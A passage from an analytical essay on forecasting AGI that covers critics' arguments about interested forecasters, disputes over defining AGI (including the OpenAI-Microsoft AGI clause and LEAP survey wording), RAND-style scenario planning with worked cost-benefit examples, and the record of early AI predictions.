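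The same reasoning changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have argued for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. AI Now argues that once the subject is AGI, people who understand AI are treated as authorities on medicine, schools and work, while the people who work in those areas are sidelined. Barkett makes a similar point about people in poor countries, who appear in both essays as beneficiaries of AGI but have no part in deciding what it should be.

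O'Sullivan lists decisions that the public could make without technical training, such as whether police should use software to predict crime, whether a city should allow facial recognition, and whether to build AGI at all. Workers could help set the rules for software that manages them, and governments could own some of the computing power or make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it. O'Sullivan thinks that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these questions and from the harm AI already does.

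Warnings about AI can narrow the debate as much as promises do. AI Now says that people who warn of extinction advertise the power of the systems they fear, and have helped reduce the discussion to whether AI development should go faster or slower.

### Interest and truth

A person who benefits from making a claim may still be right. How much to discount the claim depends on how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

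Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is less than five years away, and the head of an AI company then announces that it is. If the company head would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the observer's estimate should rise only to about 33%. If the same claim came from an independent expert who would make it 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 63%. The company head's self-interest therefore makes the announcement much weaker evidence, but it gives the observer no reason to go below 30%.

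If company leaders' stake in AI makes their forecasts less reliable, other people's forecasts matter more. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel have no obvious stake in an AI company. They also think AGI is likely this century but expect it much later than company leaders do, which fits the idea that having a stake shortens forecasts. But some of the shortest forecasts come from people who gave up a position in the industry. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Todd's comparison also found that company leaders had overestimated recent progress only slightly.

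Some versions of the critics' argument are also hard to test. Lindsay suspects that AI companies support safety regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. Belsunces Gonçalves describes opposition to regulation, from investors such as Andreessen and Peter Thiel, as another way for the technology elite to keep its power. If supporting and opposing regulation are both bids for power, it is difficult to say what a forecaster could do to avoid being accused of seeking it. Yudkowsky's proposal for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs is particularly hard to fit into this argument, since it would end the companies' main business.

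The critics reply that their main objection holds even if the forecasters are sincere and correct. AI Now names Hinton among those whose warnings have helped the industry, whatever their intentions. Barkett writes that Altman's and Amodei's visions cannot replace public deliberation, whether or not the two men are right. O'Sullivan says that the proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether AGI arrives.

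That reply works for the question of who should decide. If Altman's dates are right, the question of why a few companies should control the result is more urgent. The reply works less well for the complaint that AGI gets too much attention, because the right amount depends partly on how likely AGI is and how soon it might come. A government that devotes much of its AI policy to superintelligence is making a mistake if superintelligence is a century away, but probably not if it is three years away.

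Some critics rely on the claim that AGI is remote. Belsunces Gonçalves treats it as technically infeasible. AI Now cites a survey published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These are claims about the technology, so later progress counts for or against them, as with any other forecast.

### Those who gain from doubt

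People who say AI is overrated have interests of their own. Torres was a longtermist before turning against the movement. Gebru told Truthdig that its followers' hold on AI funding was "preventing me from doing my job". AI Now campaigns for attention to AI systems already in use, which is easier to win if AGI is not imminent. Researchers who work on alternatives to today's neural networks stand to gain if those networks reach a limit. Investors in AI companies can profit from doubt as well as from excitement, because governments that dismiss predictions of catastrophe are less likely to restrict the companies.

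Their statements, like a company head's, deserve to be discounted for self-interest and then judged on the evidence. Lindsay's are fairly easy to judge because they include a forecast. Lindsay writes that the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 is "approximately zero", because computers cannot make the moral and institutional commitments on which human judgment depends. Lindsay also argues that the real security problems of AI concern organizations and politics, which are Lindsay's own academic field.

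If "approximately zero" means 0.1%, Lindsay's logarithmic score will be almost perfect if 2041 passes without AGI, and −6.9 if AGI arrives by then. But Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. A company could build highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter but would not make Lindsay's forecast wrong.

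## The view that AGI is too poorly defined to forecast

In September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. OpenAI had just released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). ARC Prize, which had produced one of the model's most striking test results, said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Wu (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that shortly before the release, Altman had called AGI an extremely vague term and come close to dismissing it as marketing.

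In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay on their blog AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if informed people cannot tell whether AGI exists today, it is unclear what a forecast of its arrival means. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and whose use changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither an obvious arrival nor such immediate effects. People care about AGI because of its expected effects but have to define it by what a system can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a system's capabilities are only weakly connected to its effects.

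### Uneven abilities

GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it is to choose a threshold for AGI. Wu reports that it scored 97.6% on a set of very difficult math problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on a test that resembles ordinary office work. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that let it keep its hidden reasoning between requests.

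The required reliability also makes a large difference. The model's time horizon was 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Anyone defining AGI has to decide which tests count, how often the system must succeed, and whether to judge the model alone or together with the software around it. AGI may already be here under the most generous choices and could be years away under the strictest.

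Mertens and colleagues found little sign of a sudden jump in ability that would make a threshold easier to choose. Across more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, AI improved continuously and broadly, rather than in sudden jumps on a few narrow groups of tasks. This supports the claim that no natural threshold exists. It also suggests that abilities grow more evenly than the critics say, at least in text-based work. If AI improves on most tasks together, it may meet several definitions of AGI within a few years of each other.

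### Three ways to define AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many existing definitions into three groups and find a serious flaw in each.

Some definitions depend on AI's effect on the world. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this definition could be very useful, but they argue that it describes the state of the world, so no laboratory test could show that a system meets it. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't allow this, however capable the system is.

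Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect or learns new skills as people do. Researchers have trouble observing this directly, so they test behavior instead. The Turing test is the best-known example, but developers have built systems that pass such tests without the humanlike qualities the tests were meant to detect.

The most common definitions of AGI use benchmark performance. A Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", for instance, relies on exam questions in math, physics and computer science. Developers can train AI to do well on such exams without making it useful at work.

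The objection to definitions based on economic effects is weaker for jobs that people already do remotely. A company can give the same assignments to an AI agent and human contractors, have experienced people judge the results, and learn a good deal without waiting for the whole economy to change. The objection is much stronger for jobs that depend on legal authority, physical access or other people's trust.

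### AI as a "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor call their broader position "AI as normal technology", after a longer paper of that name. They expect AI to become much more capable but to change the economy over decades, as electricity, computing and the internet did. Companies first have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganize work, while governments adapt laws. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. The period was revolutionary because that growth continued for so long.

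Slow adoption also changes what an AI must do to qualify as AGI. When AI makes a task cheap, the task accounts for less of the value of human work, and people shift to tasks that AI can't yet do. "Most economically valuable work" may therefore refer to different work in 2035 than it does today. The LEAP panel's definition partly avoids this problem by comparing AI with how professionals performed in 2025.

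Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about risk depends on a distinction between a system's capability and the power people give it. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both the capability to prove unsolved theorems and the power to order materials and direct experiments, which requires someone to grant access. Narayanan and Kapoor think business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, will keep AI under human supervision. They therefore reject the idea that people can no longer stay in control once AI passes a critical level of ability.

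They also doubt that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. AI already does a significant part of AI research, they write, but costs, the need for real-world data and researchers' tendency to work on the same popular ideas could all limit how much this speeds up progress. They admit they could be wrong and recommend early-warning systems for AI that improves itself. The label "AGI" doesn't help with this, in their view, because a company might have AGI without self-improving AI, or the reverse.

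If this argument is right, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently. But the argument also depends on forecasts that events can contradict, including that adoption will be slow and that AI will speed up research only to a limited extent. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably is evidence against the forecast about research.

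The evidence on adoption is more mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely to be adding staff. It also cites a finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below the expected level. In San Francisco, a shop run by an AI system lost $62,000 in its first four months after falling behind on the rent and approving leave indiscriminately. We can't infer how long adoption will take from the jobs figures or the shop's losses, but the shop illustrates how AI can score well on tests and still run a business badly.

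### How wording changes the date

The best evidence that forecasts depend on the wording of the question comes from AI Impacts. In its 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 and of full automation of labor in 2116, 69 years later.

The main difference between AI Impacts' definitions is that HLMI covers every *task* and full automation of labor covers every *occupation*. Both definitions concern only feasibility. Since an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should then be feasible no later than HLMI, but the survey puts full automation later.

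AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Respondents in earlier surveys also gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The figures reported by Sandkühler and colleagues imply a gap of 104 years in 2022, with HLMI in 2060 and full automation in 2164. The dates for a 10% chance are much closer together. In 2023 they were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

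One possible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think about employers, licenses and customers, even though the question is only about feasibility. Another is that respondents think a job involves more than its separate tasks. The survey does not show which is right. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions and put the chance of human-level AI at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, a range that covers most of the disputed period.

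Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition stays the same, different ways of asking the question can move the date by 10 to 15 years. The effect was far larger in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Yarrow Bouchard drew attention to this result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). One of the institute's researchers replied that the gap mainly reflects the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That is reasonable, and the effect on AGI dates is probably much smaller.

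These results are a good reason not to quote 2047 as the year researchers expect AGI. The surveys are more reliable as a record of changing opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier under both wordings, by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for full automation.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

A forecast also needs someone to decide whether it came true. Forecasters and companies have tried several arrangements for making that decision, and each leaves room for dispute.

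| Forecast or contract | Who decides | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question on AGI | Metaculus, using four written conditions | Whether a system that meets all four is what people meant by AGI |
| LEAP question on AGI | A majority of the panelists | Whether they voted on the written definition or on their own idea of AGI |
| 2022 tournament question | Nick Bostrom | Whether Bostrom's standard is reasonable, and what it means if he makes no statement |
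| OpenAI and Microsoft, before October 2025 | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI made the decision for commercial reasons |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with an independent panel to verify | How the panel should apply the contract's definition |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing that depends on AGI, because the terms have fixed dates |

A checklist leaves little room for judgment once the question opens, but whoever writes it has to guess years ahead which tests will still seem important. A vote or an expert's verdict can take account of things nobody foresaw, but forecasters then have to predict people's opinions as well as the technology. For example, someone who expects AI to meet LEAP's definition in 2035, but expects most panelists to take three years to agree that it has, should answer 2038.

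Even a careful definition can shift in use. In its summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's AGI question in two ways. The main text sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. If the institute can mix up the two standards in one article, panelists voting in 2040 could easily do the same.

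### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but too loosely to settle a dispute between two companies.

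In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was more precise than the charter but had little to do with intelligence, since a narrow product with enough customers might pass. Someone would also have had to judge whether a system was "able" to make money it had not yet made.

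OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

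That arrangement lasted six months. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft has a license through 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake thus replaced AGI with calendar dates. OpenAI said the change would make things more predictable, but the same agreement also let it sell its products through other cloud providers, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been the only motive. The episode is strong evidence that AGI is a poor trigger for a contract, but weaker evidence against forecasting it, because a forecaster can accept some uncertainty about how a question will resolve, whereas a company may not want so much money to depend on it.

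### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Asking a panel to decide can cause confusion even before the vote. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first misreported as a probability.

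Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, the chance that Biden wins the election may be much higher than 55%. Similarly, two panelists could both predict that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", even if one is almost certain of that figure and the other thinks it only slightly more likely than not.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through an example. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panelist also thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and with 20% probability if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

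(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

LEAP's actual question was about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". If 90% would choose it in the first case and 20% in the second, the average expected share is again about 36%. That is the best answer under the institute's rule, which penalizes the square of the error. If the rule penalized the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

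On the same assumptions, a panelist who answers 23% believes the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. Real panelists considered three scenarios and had different opinions of one another, so nobody can convert the published average into a probability this way. But the example shows how misleading the original wording could be.

The institute had corrected its report by early December 2025. The new wording describes the question accurately but doesn't show how panelists understood the question when they answered. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what it was asking. One panelist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects many others did too.

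The institute's researchers had a good reason to ask about votes. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct answer, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also said that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not invalidate the other results, but proposed asking panelists for their own probability as well as a prediction about the panel. This seems clearly better, since their own probability would show what they believe and the prediction would let the institute check their accuracy.

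Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher. Panelists had no less ambitious option, so they might have taken this one as the least they should expect. A researcher who worked on the report replied that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who read the same description can therefore make different forecasts because they disagree about the present.

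### Goalposts that move both ways

People who expect AGI soon often complain, with some justification, that skeptics keep raising the standard for what counts as AGI. Wu recalls that when computers beat champions at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, people briefly thought general intelligence must be close, then decided that success in a game with clear rules proved much less. Wu now makes a similar argument about GPT-6 Astra, which does best when a task has clear rules and a checkable answer. Huxiu sets an even harder test. It argues that if AGI had arrived, the debate about it would be over, so the continuing disagreement shows that it has not. Under this test, a few determined skeptics could prevent any system from ever counting as AGI.

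The standards for what counts as AI and AGI have also become less demanding. In the 1950s the founders of AI wanted machines with the full range of human intelligence, but by about 2000 people were calling chess programs and spam filters AI. According to Huxiu, a group that included Shane Legg adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s to recover the original ambition. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the new term has since loosened too. In 2025 some commentators called OpenAI's o3 a kind of AGI, although according to Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel.

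OpenAI's use of the term has also changed. Its charter still defines AGI, but when a reporter asked Brockman in September 2026 whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept. In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Under the old contract, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights if OpenAI had formally declared AGI. By September a declaration would have had no such effect, so OpenAI's executives could use the term much more freely.

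### Arbitrary definitions and named tasks

An arbitrary definition can still be clear enough to test. People don't suddenly change when they turn eighteen, but anyone can check their age from a birth certificate. LEAP's question would have been just as testable with a threshold of 85% of tasks instead of 90%, as long as the threshold stayed the same after people made their forecasts.

This answers the claim that nobody can forecast AGI, but not the claim that the forecasts are unimportant. If little changes when AI crosses the 90% line, a forecast of that date isn't very useful to a government. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving dates for several thresholds and asking separately about adoption and economic effects.

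Surveys can also ask about particular tasks instead of AGI. In the 2023 survey by Sandkühler and colleagues, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing site and fine-tune a language model. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute also asked what length of task AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured one of Anthropic's models at 3.1 hours.

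Nobody forecasting AGI could have received feedback so quickly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to benchmarks still applies, because developers can train for a well-known test, and success on software tasks may not carry over to other work. As forecasters name a task more precisely, they can infer less about the whole economy from its completion.

Better definitions would not end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Much of their disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and what might stop it.

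## The view that forecasts are planning tools

Sarma and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to, and conclude that governments can't wait for them to agree. In a report for RAND, they recommend treating AGI forecasts as defense planners treat scenarios. Planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. Sarma and colleagues think American agencies should prepare for the early arrival of AGI for the same reasons. They consider preparing for a range of possible AI futures much more important than predicting the exact date.

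They still care somewhat about accuracy. They consider the general shift toward earlier dates a real signal that justifies contingency planning, but they rate specific dates among the least reliable evidence. They write that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little practical difference to decision-makers.

RAND has also run such exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants could look for gaps in the government's response without first agreeing on how likely such an accident was.

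Accuracy is harder to leave out when the scenario is about AGI itself. In "Two Moonshots", another scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support, while China pursues a large program of its own. Participants found they had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timeline were true, which meant deciding which forecasts to believe.

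### Unequal costs

The case for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have hired experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, but both will have been useful in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares early preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire.

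A small example with invented numbers shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that being unprepared for early AGI costs 50 units, and that preparation prevents half of that loss. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives early. Without preparation the expected cost is 50*p*. With preparation it is the price of preparing plus 25*p*. Preparation is therefore worthwhile when

p > price of preparation / loss prevented

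If preparation costs 1, the threshold is 1/25, or 4%. If it costs 10, the threshold is 10/25, or 40%. The last two columns of the table use the probabilities of the two imaginary forecasters from earlier, B (15%) and A (60%).

| Choice (invented numbers) | Cost if AGI is early | Cost if it is not | Expected cost at 15% | Expected cost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not prepare | 50 | 0 | 7.5 | 30 |
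| Prepare, at a price of 1 | 26 | 1 | 4.75 | 16 |
| Prepare, at a price of 10 | 35 | 10 | 13.75 | 25 |

At a price of 1, A and B should both prepare, so a government doesn't need to know which of them is right. At a price of 10, only A should prepare, so the government has to judge whose forecast is more accurate.

The threshold also depends on how well the preparation works. If it prevented only a tenth of the loss, even the cheap version would need a probability above 20%. A forecast of AGI next year raises the probability in the calculation, but it lowers the benefit of any program that takes five years to build. Sarma and colleagues admit that much of what they recommend may not be ready in time if AGI arrives within one to four years. They take this as a reason to hurry and to start with whatever can be done quickly.

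A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't show how much of the loss a measure would prevent. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

### What to do now and what can wait

Some measures are worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technology nobody has thought of yet. For governments, Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only if AGI is close, such as imposing strict safety requirements in the near future, or only if it is not, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to be open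 about which assumption a policy depends on.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to national security. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

A measure can also be useful on every timeline without being urgent. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, spending more on manual searches for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do the job far faster. Preparing for advanced nanotechnology can mostly wait too, because AI should be able to help by the time the technology arrives.

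Other opportunities disappear early. Neither the United States nor China knows which of them would lead after an intelligence explosion, so each might agree to share power and resources with the other. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with everything. A guaranteed 20% share gives it the same amount on average, and is better if the first fifth is worth more to the country than each additional fifth. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The two countries would therefore need to negotiate while the outcome is still uncertain, and that period may end well before AGI arrives.

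### Signs that should prompt a rethink

The third part of RAND's approach is to decide in advance which developments should make planners reconsider. Sarma and colleagues match the type of evidence to the type of policy. Planners should base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. They can base help for workers on measured job losses and wage changes, but governments need to set up retraining programs and unemployment benefits beforehand, since these take years of legislative and administrative work.

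Their two examples of triggers are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests almost the same threshold, the automation of half of machine learning researchers' labor, as an agreed marker that an intelligence explosion has begun. Without an agreed marker, each advance might look too modest to act on.

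RAND's report is less clear about what should happen when a trigger is met. It calls for concrete triggers but later warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. That experience could also support a firmer commitment. If nobody has committed to act at 50%, officials can decide when it is reached that it matters less than they had thought.

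*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favors "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government promises a particular safeguard if a test reveals a particular danger. Until then, the main work is designing and running the test. This limits the preparation needed in advance, but it requires a measurement that people trust. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers already differ widely, and AI companies hold most of the data on how far they have automated their own research.

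### Whether unreliable probabilities can guide policy

The main objection to this way of planning is that nobody knows what probability to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. Car insurers use records of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the observed frequency of small impacts with a physical model. They argue that neither method works for human extinction from AI, so forecasters' numbers are personal judgments.

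Those judgments vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If the loss in the invented example were 2,000 instead of 50, a measure that costs 10 and prevents half the loss would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss was above 1%. The median expert would therefore approve the measure, but the median superforecaster would not. A government would have no good way to tell from the tournament which of them was right.

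If the imagined loss is large enough, even this disagreement no longer affects the decision. With a loss of five million, the same measure is worthwhile at any probability above four in a million. Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Sarma and colleagues warn that their own argument, taken to extremes, "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending". They add that some harms of precaution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

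The effects of a policy may be as uncertain as the risk it addresses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Making AI widely available has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit, prevents a loss of 25 units if AGI arrives early, and does 10 units of harm if it does not. The measure is worthwhile only if the probability of early AGI is above about 31%, compared with 4% if it did no harm.

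Restrictions may also become more burdensome over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that nuclear controls could work because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A government determined to keep a dangerous capability scarce would have to control more and more models, including those anyone can download. The essay asks supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

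Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, but they think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful to governments, especially when less is at stake. The main dispute is over burdensome restrictions. They support many of the measures on RAND's list, including more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and international cooperation, because these would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

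### The estimate behind doing nothing

A government that rejects a measure because the probabilities are unreliable is still making a choice, even if it does nothing. If it accepts the other numbers in the first example but refuses to spend 1 unit on preparation, its decision makes sense only if the chance of early AGI is below 4%, whether or not it ever estimated that chance.

In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to the idea that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain they were safe. Its main example is the economist Tyler Cowen's description of the debate over COVID-19 in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a disaster. Others pointed out that the world rarely changes so quickly and that the alarming forecasts depended on unproven assumptions.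 The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess, because certainty might have come too late.

One justified alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are justified, and the AI Futures Project mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as an unjustified one. But preparation can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false, provided it costs much less than the losses it would prevent. If preparing for each alarm costs a government 1 unit of money and saves 25 when the danger is real, the government breaks even when one alarm in 25 is real. If preparing costs 10, two in five must be real to break even.

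Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer that does not depend on expected harm. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. The AI Futures Project doubts that they apply this standard consistently, since their own wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination might not meet it. The principle is still a good reason to demand more evidence for a licensing law than for a larger testing budget, but it does not reduce the risk. A reader commenting on their 2024 essay agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also help if it is high.

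### A good plan and a wrong forecast

When forecasts are used as planning tools, forecasters can't necessarily claim a plan's success as evidence for their forecasts. Suppose a government hires AI evaluators because a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. AGI does not arrive, but in 2031 the evaluators find a serious security flaw in an ordinary AI system. Hiring them was a good decision. But they would have been just as likely to find the flaw if a rival forecast had been the right one, so their success is no evidence for the 60% forecast, and the absence of AGI still counts against it.

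People who defend a forecast because it is useful for planning cannot count the plan's success toward the forecaster's record. Planning scenarios are easily mistaken for predictions, because planners deliberately choose severe scenarios and outsiders may assume that an agency expects whatever it prepares for. This confusion could affect what happens, since forecasts can influence the events they describe.

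*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, recommends stating probabilities alongside scenarios so that people can see who predicts AI progress accurately. A government that did this could keep its evaluators in 2031 and still record that A's forecast had scored badly.

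## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Skeptics often cite the pioneers who thought the work would take about twenty years. People with short timelines tend to cite the past few years, when AI has mostly exceeded expectations. The early forecasts were largely about when human-level AI would arrive, while the recent ones are mostly about benchmark scores.

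### The pioneers' dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the lecture's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics admired. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

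The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. Simon was right that computers would master chess, but the date he gave was 30 years too early. When William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked him for the source of the predictions, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

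Other early forecasts were less clear than people remember. Muehlhauser traced many of them to their original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. But Simon was discussing comparative advantage, which lets people keep jobs that machines could also do. The context therefore softens his economic forecast more than his forecast of what machines could do, which failed.

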